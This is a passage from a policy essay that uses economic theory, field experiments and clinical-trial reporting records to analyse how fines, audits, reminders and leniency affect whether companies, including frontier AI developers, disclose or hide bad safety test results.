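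However, a list of tests may not be enough by itself. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, describe earlier work in which trial registries failed to end selective reporting. A registry shows that a company looked for information, but trials can be inconclusive, so a company with a bad result could probably still pretend that it had learned nothing. A database of results worked better in their model because companies that really had learned nothing could prove it. A regulator relying on the list therefore has to ask for the results of inconclusive tests too, as the FDA does with abandoned trials.

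The theory also requires somebody to act on the suspicion that silence raises. Grossman's buyers pay less when a seller stays silent, and an agency that licenses reactors can refuse the licence. California's officials have no such power over the release of AI models, and a court would not fine a company merely because its silence looked suspicious. A silent AI developer might lose wary customers, but many of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers.

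### The expected fine

Once silence is profitable, a penalty has to outweigh the profit. Economists commonly follow Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, in which deterrence depends on the expected fine, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, likewise assumes that companies under a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of complying. A company that thinks this way will report a bad result if

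chance of detection × fine > gain from silence.

Suppose the developer would lose $50 million by reporting its two alarming results, because it would have to postpone a launch. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for a violation, would not deter it from hiding them, since it would still be $49 million better off even if the state were certain to discover the omission. The European Union's maximum fine, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would deter the developer if the chance of detection exceeded 50/600, or about 8%.

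The way a law counts violations can matter more than the size of each fine. The table compares several ways of counting them, all for the same $50 million gain.

| Penalty | Total fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for the whole report | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million for each of the two missing results | $2 million | No chance is high enough |
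| $10,000 a day for a year | $3.65 million | No chance is high enough |
| $300,000 a day for a year | $110 million | 46% |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 14% |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 8% |

US law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to post clinical trial results. Dahm and colleagues note that several writers consider this too little. The $300,000 row is close to the NRC's maximum. Under SB 53, a court might well count an incomplete report as one violation, because the law requires the report by the day of release, which looks like a single deadline. California's Attorney General could still argue that it is a new violation every day.

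This rough calculation assumes the maximum fine, but regulators often impose much less. If the European Commission fined the developer a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83%. The calculation also leaves out other losses, since a company that hides results may lose customers, face lawsuits and have to give back some of its gain. If the developer lost its entire $50 million gain when the state discovered the omission, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 98%. A full loss seems unlikely, because a launch that has already happened on time is hard to undo.

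The chance of detection is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, because nobody outside the company knows how many omissions go unnoticed. Dahm and colleagues suggest that their detection probability can include discovery through lawsuits, whistleblowers and journalists as well as inspections. A law that protects whistleblowers can therefore increase deterrence without raising the fine.

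### When enforcement makes silence more attractive

Becker's reasoning suggests that a government should set the highest possible fine and save money on inspections, because a small chance of a huge fine deters as well as a large chance of a small one. Dahm and colleagues show why this approach may not work for hidden test results. In their model, the public becomes more confident in a company when inspectors look for problems and find none, even if the company has hidden a bad result.

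Suppose that half of all products are dangerous and that a company's own test has a one in two chance of revealing whether its product is safe. If companies report only good results and nobody inspects, a silent company's product has a one in three chance of being safe. If inspectors find half of the dangerous products, a silent company's product that passes inspection has a one in two chance. Better inspections catch more omissions but also raise the value of each omission they miss. Under some conditions, a government that improves its inspections must also raise the fine to maintain deterrence. The same could happen with Illinois's annual audits of AI developers if the public trusts a clean audit too much.

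Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that over a wide range of assumptions, sellers who must compensate buyers for hiding information disclose less often when damages are higher. Buyers in the model know they will be compensated if a seller turns out to have hidden something, so they pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. The damages are proportional to the overpayment, so unless they are very high, they reduce the seller's gain from silence without eliminating it.

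This matters less for safety regulators, who usually collect fines for the government. A fine does not reassure customers in the same way, and in Dahm and colleagues' model a higher fine always reduces selective reporting. Honest companies also have reasons to welcome strict enforcement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) summarises a model in which strong enforcement increases companies' desire for mandatory disclosure, presumably because it makes outsiders more likely to believe their good results.

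### Tests that companies decide not to run

A duty to report bad results also gives companies a reason not to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company reveals good results and hides bad ones, so the information is worth more to it than when it must reveal both. Fewer companies therefore pay for tests when disclosure is mandatory, which could leave them with little to disclose.

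Suppose a weapons test has a 20% chance of producing a result that would cost the developer $50 million to report. The test is also worth $6 million to the developer for other reasons, such as finding faults early. If the developer can keep the result to itself, it will run the test. If it must report the result, the expected cost of reporting is $10 million, so it will not run the test, because it would expect to lose $4 million.

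When enforcement is imperfect, a developer with a bad result will hide it if the expected fine is less than the $50 million cost of reporting it. The developer can anticipate this when deciding whether to test. The table assumes a $600 million fine and compares the test worth $6 million with a more useful one worth $12 million.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine for hiding | Expected cost of testing | Test worth $6 million | Test worth $12 million |
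|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 million | $2.4 million | Runs it and hides a bad result | Runs it and hides a bad result |
| 6% | $36 million | $7.2 million | Does not run it | Runs it and hides a bad result |
| 10% | $60 million | $10 million | Does not run it | Runs it and reports any result |

At a 6% chance of detection, the fine is too weak to make any developer report a bad result, but strong enough to stop developers from running the less useful test. At 10%, the law works as legislators intended for the more useful test, but developers still don't run the other one. Dahm and colleagues found more generally that, in their model, enforcement discourages testing even when it is too lenient to prevent selective reporting.

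The tests at risk are therefore those that benefit the company least. Customers may insist on tests of whether a model writes reliable software, but a test of whether it can help build a weapon mainly produces bad news. Developers have other reasons to run such tests, including their reputations and the promises in their published frameworks, but nobody has a good estimate of how much these add to a test's value to them.

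The problem is worse when developers already suspect a bad result. A developer that sees a 5% chance of one expects a reporting cost of $2.5 million and runs the $6 million test. One that sees a 60% chance expects a cost of $30 million and does not, so the developers with the most reason to test are the least likely to do it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that owners often know more than buyers even before they investigate, and show that mandatory disclosure then no longer produces the best outcome. Polinsky and Shavell mention a partial remedy in a footnote. Consumers who understand that worried companies avoid testing will assume that an untested product is riskier than average. A regulator who knows that the developer ran no test can assume the same.

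Wendy Wagner, a law professor, has studied deliberate ignorance without using economic models. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) covers chemical makers. Wagner (2004) argued more broadly that the law does not require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and that it subjects those that do to additional regulation. She added that companies also spend money to discredit public research when the stakes are high. Wagner (2024) extended the argument to lawsuits in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*. Victims need scientific evidence to claim that a product harmed them, so a company can fend off claims by controlling the research.

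None of this shows that companies should be free to hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under voluntary disclosure, companies in their model run more tests and so publish more good news, which leads consumers to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. That benefit is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure where a single hidden danger could kill many people. A better argument, which their basic model leaves out, is that a company that privately learns of a danger may fix it. But the company may also launch the product anyway, and the regulator would not know about the danger.

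The economic literature does not uniformly support the objection either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that companies investigate more if they can keep quiet about what they find. But he thought voluntary disclosure gives them too much incentive to investigate, since some of what they learn has no value to society, and he favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers.

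### Requiring the test itself

Lawmakers could respond by making the test compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also require them to disclose what they find. The developer in the example loses $4 million by running the test, so a penalty slightly above that for skipping it would be enough if it were sure to be imposed. If the law names the test, officials can notice that it is missing far more easily than they can notice a hidden result. A moderate fine for not testing can therefore work alongside a much larger one for hiding results. The larger fine is useless on its own if companies can stop testing.

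Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to choose the tests. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they do not have to test with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Choosing tests for AI is harder still, because officials may learn little about this year's models from a test that was demanding last year. A developer could also run a required test half-heartedly, such as by giving the model poor instructions or too little time, and then truthfully report that the model had failed to help with a weapon.

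Licensing avoids part of the problem because a company that cannot sell a product without test results would spend up to the product's entire profit to get them. This is why drug companies run expensive trials. They have much less reason to run an optional study of whether a drug they already sell causes heart attacks. A regulator can also run tests itself, as the European Commission may under the AI Act, but it needs staff who can test about as well as the developer can.

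Courts could provide another incentive. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes treating failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, even if nobody can show a physical injury. Strict liability for harm would also help in theory. Polinsky and Shavell show that if companies must always compensate injured consumers, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because consumers no longer need to know the risk and prices reflect it. This result does not hold if the harm exceeds what the company can pay or falls on people who never bought the product. Both are likely in the catastrophes that the frontier AI laws address.

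### Saying less to stay safe

SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which extends to interviews and blog posts, can suppress honest statements that no law requires. Suppose that a frank post about weapons testing is worth $20,000 to the developer in goodwill. If its lawyers see a 3% chance that somebody will call the post misleading, and expect the resulting dispute to cost $1 million, the expected cost is $30,000 and the developer will not publish. A $1 million fine can therefore suppress a blog post, yet be far too small to make the developer report a result that it would gain $50 million by hiding.

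Dahm and colleagues describe a related 2014 finding by Corts about advertising. If it is expensive to learn a product's quality, society benefits when companies make speculative claims that sometimes turn out to be false. Very severe penalties deter these claims too, so the best penalty is limited.

Penalties for hiding bad news can also make companies say less about good news. *No news is good news* (2016) models managers who fear lawsuits. The market treats silence as a favourable sign because a manager with bad news would have had to reveal it, so managers with moderately good news stay silent and save the cost of announcing it. The Supreme Court rejected much the same inference as a matter of law in *Macquarie*, but officials may still make it. If they overestimate how well the penalties work, a developer that files nothing alarming will reassure them whether or not it has anything to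 hide.

SB 53's compulsory transparency reports and good-faith exception limit the damage, but they do little to protect optional statements, because a cautious lawyer will still advise against publishing a post that could be defended. California could limit its ban on misleading statements to the documents it requires, but a developer could then mislead the public in an interview. The current rule seems better as long as the required reports contain most of what matters. If they become short and vague, the public will rely more on informal remarks by staff, and discouraging those remarks will do more harm.

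### Leniency for companies that come forward

Once a company has hidden something, a heavier penalty gives it more to lose by confessing. If fines accumulate at $1 million a day, admitting an omission that a new manager discovers after a year could cost $365 million, while keeping quiet for another day adds at most $1 million.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed how a government can encourage people to report their own violations. They found that self-reporting saves the government money, because it does not have to detect those who come forward, and lets violators pay a sure penalty instead of risking a larger one.

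The discount for confessing can be small relative to the expected fine. With a $600 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, a company that has hidden its results expects to pay $60 million. If the state offers to accept $55 million from companies that come forward, the company will confess. The offer hardly weakens deterrence, because a company that planned to hide its results and confess later would pay $55 million to gain $50 million.

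A complete amnesty would be a mistake if companies expected it. A developer could hide the results, launch on time and confess the next day, keeping the whole $50 million. Governments can avoid this by forgiving only omissions made before the amnesty was announced, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did with chemical companies in 1991. A permanent discount for confessing has to leave a penalty larger than the gain. It should also stop being available once officials begin to investigate, or companies would wait to see whether anybody became suspicious.

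Safety regulators have a reason for leniency beyond the two benefits Kaplow and Shavell identify. A late report of two alarming weapons tests may still let officials warn others or press for safeguards before anyone is harmed. This could justify a larger discount than the enforcement savings alone would, even if it weakened deterrence somewhat. Leniency also makes it safer for a company to check its old reports, for instance for results that a database dropped, because finding an omission no longer exposes it to the full fine.

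A smaller fine for a company that comes forward does little for a manager who deleted results, because he may still be prosecuted for falsifying records. He may also help decide whether the company comes forward.

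## Experiments on reminders, auditors and disclosure

Some companies file nothing because they missed a deadline or didn't know they had to report, although economic theory usually treats a company's silence as a calculated choice. A reminder might work as well on these companies as a larger fine. Researchers can learn how much silence is deliberate by randomly choosing some companies to remind, inspect or audit, and comparing them with the rest.

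### Reminding sponsors of the law

Maruani and colleagues tested email reminders in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2014. US law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post summary results on a public registry, and the researchers chose 379 trials whose sponsors had apparently not complied. These were Phase IV trials, which study drugs already on the market, with at least one site in the United States, according to the trade magazine *Applied Clinical Trials*. The researchers sent personalised emails about the legal requirement to the people responsible for 190 of the trials and did not contact those responsible for the other 189.

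After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%, a statistically significant difference, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

The effect looks stronger in a second analysis that left out 48 trials. The published figures imply that all 48 had posted results within three months, probably because their sponsors had submitted them before the emails arrived. Among the remaining trials, 12% in the email group posted results within six months, compared with 3% of the others.

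Both groups faced the same possible fine of up to $10,000 a day, so the emails must have worked in some other way. They may have reached people who had forgotten the duty or did not know about it, or made sponsors feel watched. The trial's registration, reproduced by the software company Veeva, shows that the researchers planned to make the email look like a survey, which would have made it less threatening than a letter from the FDA. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a similar result from a German trial registry. Five weeks after the registry emailed researchers about unfinished registrations, 11% of those registrations were complete, compared with 4% where it had sent nothing.

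Still, three-quarters of the sponsors who received the American reminder had posted nothing six months later. The researchers counted whether sponsors posted results, not whether the results were complete, so the trial provides no evidence about half-truths. Reminders would probably do less for large AI developers, which employ lawyers to track such duties, and a reminder to file does not address a report that covers only ten of a developer's twelve weapons tests.

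### Pollution auditors paid by the polluters

Companies can also mislead a regulator by filing a false report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem through a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit an annual audit. The factory chooses a certified audit firm and pays it. The auditors are supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the factory and the regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. It can also close a factory that submits no audit, or cut off its water and electricity.

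Auditors seemed to charge too little to do all this work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Auditors who did this combined deliberate ignorance with lying, since they avoided finding out how much a factory polluted and then certified that it polluted little.

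All 473 factories in two regions that had to submit these audits took part in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules covering the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
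- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, at the same places in the factory and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

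Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old rules. They did not warn the auditors or send the results to the regulator. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

### Reported and measured pollution

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where someone inventing a number might put it to avoid attention. The colleges' readings did not cluster there, as they would have if the factories had been aiming to stay just within the limit.

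The table shows how the new rules changed this. The last row gives under-reporting in standard deviations, which measure how widely the colleges' readings varied, so that pollutants measured in different units can be averaged.

| Comparison of auditors' and colleges' readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
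| How much more often auditors than colleges found a pollutant within its limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting of all pollutants | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms had clients in both groups, and these firms reported more violations at factories under the new rules. The rules therefore did more than attract more honest auditors. The evidence is weaker when limited to the measurements that the colleges repeated. In those measurements, the improvement in accuracy within the same firms was 0.15 standard deviations rather than 0.21, and it could have been due to chance.

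Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each of the four changes alone, so they could not separate the effects. The timing suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but did not jump at the other factories. The checks may also have had their own effect. An audit firm reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked one of its clients.

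### Cleaner factories and missing reports

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed pollution at factories in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The regulator's sanctions probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in less than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits were therefore a serious threat mainly to the worst polluters, which were the factories that cut their pollution. The size of the average reduction is less certain because it depends partly on extremely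 high readings from a few factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The new rules did not solve the problem of factories that filed nothing. Between 26% and 36% of factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Some had closed or claimed that the requirement did not apply to them, and others took the risk. The researchers also saw signs that especially dirty factories were not filing under the old rules, which would make sense given how the regulator treated the worst readings.

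The Gujarat study found no clear evidence that stricter checks on what companies report lead more of them to report nothing, which the economic theory of disclosure suggests could happen. Factories under the new rules were slightly less likely to submit an audit in the first year and slightly more likely in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest shift, and the law required factories to file.

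Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor. Illinois could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It could also have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests.

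Repeating tests would be less effective against omissions than it was against false readings in Gujarat. The rules there specified which pollutants auditors had to measure, so a missing measurement would have been noticeable. AI developers mostly choose their own tests. If a developer ran twelve weapons tests and accurately reported ten, a laboratory that repeated a fifth of those ten would confirm the results and never learn about the other two. The laboratory would need to choose from a full list of the tests the developer ran.

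The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledged that auditors might eventually collude with the people checking their work. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

### Self-reports and inspections in Norway

Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports an experiment that compared companies' reports about themselves with inspectors' findings. Norway's environmental agency wanted to check about 2,000 companies that imported products such as toys and electronics from Asia, because the products might contain hazardous substances. It had barely enforced the rules on these imports before 2007.

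The agency randomly assigned some companies to an on-site audit, in which an official visited and filled in a form. Others received a self-audit, in which they filled in the same form and posted it back. An official then judged from each form whether the company had broken any rules. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency carried out 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits.

The agency found violations in 54% of the on-site audits but only 30% of the self-audits, which is 44% fewer, not 80% fewer as Telle writes. Because the agency assigned the audits at random, the true rate of violations should have been about the same in both groups. The self-audits therefore missed nearly half of the violators that inspections would have found.

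Some companies may have hidden violations deliberately, while others may not have known the rules well enough to notice them. A law that punishes only knowing omissions would not cover omissions made out of ignorance, but strict liability would. Inspectors may also have found different kinds of violation from the ones that companies reported.

The agency also sent a randomly chosen group of companies a letter warning that it would carry out more audits and might report serious violations to the police. It later found violations at 41% of the companies that received the letter and 33% of those that did not. The difference was not statistically significant and almost disappeared after adjusting for the year and type of company. There was no sign that the letter had reduced violations.

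Telle suggests that the letter failed because the agency usually responds to a first violation with a warning. Environmental crimes in Norway can carry up to 15 years in prison, but a company that expects only a warning at first has little reason to comply before an inspector arrives, even if an inspection becomes more likely.

An actual audit had a much larger effect than the letter. The agency found violations at 26% of companies it had audited the year before and 41% of those it had not. An on-site audit cut the later violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. But most of the later audits were self-audits, and a company that had already been through one might have learned which answers cause trouble, so part of the apparent improvement could be better concealment. Telle adjusted for the type of the later audit and found much the same effect, but this does not rule out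 concealment.

Some companies did not return their self-audits. When 31 of them submitted an audit the following year, their rate of violations was similar to that of companies the agency had not audited in the earlier year. In this small group, unlike in Gujarat, failing to report was not a sign of worse compliance, so a regulator that treats every missing report as evidence of violations will sometimes be wrong.

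### Silence in the laboratory

Companies in the field experiments faced possible penalties and had other reasons to stay silent. Laboratory experiments can remove both and test the theory that companies disclose bad news because others would assume the worst if they stayed silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a two-player game. The sender privately sees a number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the receiver or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high.

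In theory, receivers should treat silence as a 1, just as Grossman's buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. But if receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding their number.

In the experiment, senders tended to show good numbers and hide bad ones. How much they hid depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders benefited from hiding bad numbers because many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

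The receivers in this game knew that the sender had a number, whereas a regulator may not know whether a company ran a test. Regulators also get little feedback, since they rarely find out what a silent company knew unless an accident, leak or inspection reveals it. If people are too trusting even in this simple game, regulators may well be too trusting when they read a safety report that gives little detail.

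The game is a limited guide to how companies behave. Players risk small sums and have no lawyers, no reputations at stake and no colleagues who might report them. A professional reviewer may also be more suspicious than someone playing a game for the first time.

### What these experiments imply about fines

None of these experiments varied the fine for leaving something out. In Becker's model of deterrence, a higher chance of detection works like a higher fine, so the more reliable checks in Gujarat can substitute for a larger penalty. But this holds only if the regulator punishes what it detects. Raising the maximum fine in Norway would probably not have changed much if companies still expected only a warning.

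The Gujarat accuracy bonus is the closest thing to a graduated penalty for misreporting. The least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) less per audit than the most accurate. This seems to have been enough to improve their reports, but the auditors did not own the factories, and under the new rules they could not lose the client by reporting bad news. A developer that would lose $50 million by delaying a launch has far more reason to misreport. The result is therefore more encouraging for rules aimed at outside evaluators than for small fines on developers.

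It is also unclear whether punishing omissions works better than punishing lies, as no published experiment appears to have compared the two in companies' reports to a regulator. An experiment could require everyone to file, then fine one group only for false statements and another for omissions too. Researchers could check the reports against a full record of what each participant knew. They could start with a laboratory game, as long as some participants had nothing to report, since that possibility makes silence hard to interpret in practice.

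No experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have tested how AI developers or their risk reports respond to penalties either. Such an experiment would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Even the Gujarat experiment, with 473 factories, was too small to separate the effects of its four changes. A government would also struggle to justify fining some developers more than others for the same violation.

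A regulator could more easily randomise within each developer. For example, it could choose at random which of a developer's models will have their full test records checked, and announce some of the checks in advance. If the reports on the models with announced checks contained more bad results than the reports on its other models, this would suggest that the developer had been leaving some out. The experiment would measure the effect of detection rather than of fines, but it would also count the results that developers had left out, which the field experiments did not do.

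## Compliance records before and after enforcement

In a 2008 study, Turner and Matthews compared medical journals with the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because companies reported the same results to two audiences. The FDA received every trial, but journals accurately reported only three of the 36 that the agency had not judged positive.

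Penalties are only one possible reason for the gap, because the FDA also had an advance list of trials to check submissions against. Editors may have rejected some negative papers as uninteresting, so the companies may not be to blame for all 22 unpublished trials, though they are more clearly to blame for the 11 trials that were published as successes. The comparison also treats the FDA's files as the full record, so it misses anything companies also withheld from the FDA.

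### The newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of their 30 trials, the FDA judged 15 positive, and journals reported all 15 that way. Journals reported seven of the other 15 in line with the FDA's view, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts 37 older trials in this group, one more than the 2008 paper did.)

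Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal. The other two appeared only in a paper that pooled them and handled dropouts differently, which produced a statistically significant benefit. The summary highlighted this benefit, but the paper did not disclose until the fifth page of the results that neither trial had succeeded on its own. Companies still told half-truths in journals, but less often. The published papers overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older ones, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

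The improvement came after several changes in the rules. In 2004 leading journal editors announced that they would publish only trials that had been on a public registry from the start, and in 2007 Congress required many trials to be registered and their results posted. But companies also faced bad publicity and lawsuits over antidepressants, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved without the new rules. The evidence also covers only four drugs, so it reflects very few independent decisions. All eight badly reported trials concerned two drugs, while the makers of the other two, both approved in 2013, published every trial faithfully.

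The list of trials in the 2022 paper suggests that trials were more likely to be published when outsiders knew about them. Of the 30 trials, 22 have an entry in a public registry, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight without an entry did not. This pattern isn't proof, because the unregistered trials may simply have been older, and few companies registered trials before 2005. But it fits the theory of disclosure, in which withholding results is harder once outsiders know that a test took place.

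*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a larger change among drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Companies posted results for 10% of the 101 trials that the 2007 law did not cover and for all 41 that it did. Among trials without a positive result, 17 of 29 went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation before the law, compared with one of six afterwards. However, the sample contains only "pivotal" trials, and Turner and colleagues point out that people often apply this label after a trial has succeeded. Both groups may therefore be missing the failures that a company would most want to hide.

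### Posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov

The 2007 law generally gives sponsors one year after a trial's main completion date to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. The duty covers most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest stage that have a connection to the United States. Anyone can see when a sponsor has missed the deadline, because the registry lists the trial without results. The FDA can therefore detect violations easily but seldom punishes them, and the record shows how sponsors behave under those conditions.

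Sponsors have slowly become more compliant. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found posted results for six of 44 sampled trials that finished between 2002 and 2006, before the law. Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that, among trials that finished between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law, sponsors had posted results on time for 13% and by September 2013 for 38%. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of trials and posted results at some point for 64%. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reported that in 2026 the FDA put the share with no results at 29.6%, which implies that about 70% had some.

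These figures are only roughly comparable, because each sample defines the covered trials differently. The duty also changed. Detailed regulations that took effect in 2017 made it somewhat clearer who had to report, and in February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from the previous decade. Outsiders also began pressing sponsors to comply. The Bennett Institute, a research group at Oxford University, runs an online tracker, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors by compliance because the FDA does not publish such figures.

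Fines can hardly explain the rise. The law allows more than $10,000 a day after adjustment for inflation, and in 2022 Turner and colleagues cited an estimate that the government had left more than $5 billion uncollected. That total is somewhat theoretical, because the daily fine starts only if a sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after the FDA notifies it. A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline, wait for a notice and then post its results with little to pay. Few sponsors receive a notice. According to *Drugmakers Failing to Make Clinical Trial Results Public, FDA Says*, in the newsletter tdefender, the trade publication Fierce Biotech counted eight notices of noncompliance between 2021 and April 2026. The FDA's own analysis found more than 3,000 trials with apparently missing results.

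On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages about these trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (National Law Review, 2026) described the messages as voluntary reminders rather than formal notices, but also as a sign of more active enforcement. If they work as well as the emails in the 2014 reminder trial, which raised posting by ten percentage points in six months, they will produce about 300 more sets of results. They may work better because they came from the regulator, while the 2014 emails came from researchers. In October the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

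Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely do, but the FDA's figure does not show how many, since outsiders do not know what the missing results contain. RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026) notes that the list included publicly funded trials and some whose sponsors may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality check. Universities also miss deadlines, often with no commercial reason to hide anything. The registry does not distinguish disorganised sponsors, which need a reminder, from those that fear for their share price, which need a credible threat.

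Two comparisons suggest that the type of duty matters. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about nine in ten overdue trials had no results on the American registry, and that almost none of them clearly fell under the US law. This is far worse than the American record, although some of the universities may have published their results elsewhere. Companies do much better with studies that the FDA specifically asks for when it approves a drug. They completed these for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 summary of research in *JAMA Network Open*. The FDA knows which study it asked for, and the company still depends on the agency's goodwill, whereas a general posting duty covers thousands of sponsors who may never deal with the FDA again.

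Even a posted result may be incomplete. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined large late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017, and found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of them. Many discrepancies may be innocent, and the study does not identify which version was wrong. But a regulator that checks only whether companies have filed will miss these discrepancies.

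In July 2025 the FDA also released more than 200 of the letters in which it explains why it will not approve a drug. Companies used to describe these letters to investors in their own words. The analyst Ritu Baral told BioSpace that they can no longer easily misrepresent the FDA's reasons, since anyone can check the letter. She and other analysts thought companies had become more forthcoming as a result. This is their opinion rather than a measured effect, but if they are right, publishing the letters discourages half-truths without fines.

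### A discount for hidden chemical studies

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires a chemical company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The section does not require the company to run any tests. There is no public list of the tests a company has run, and the EPA has no way of knowing which ones it has run, so the agency depends on the company to report bad results, much as California depends on AI developers.

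By 1990 the EPA suspected that companies were withholding reportable studies. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company would find tumours in laboratory animals, weigh them against its other evidence, decide that the chemical was probably safe for people and file nothing. The EPA maintained that a company had to report such a finding before weighing it. The developer that explains away two alarming weapons tests and reports "no significant risk" does much the same thing.

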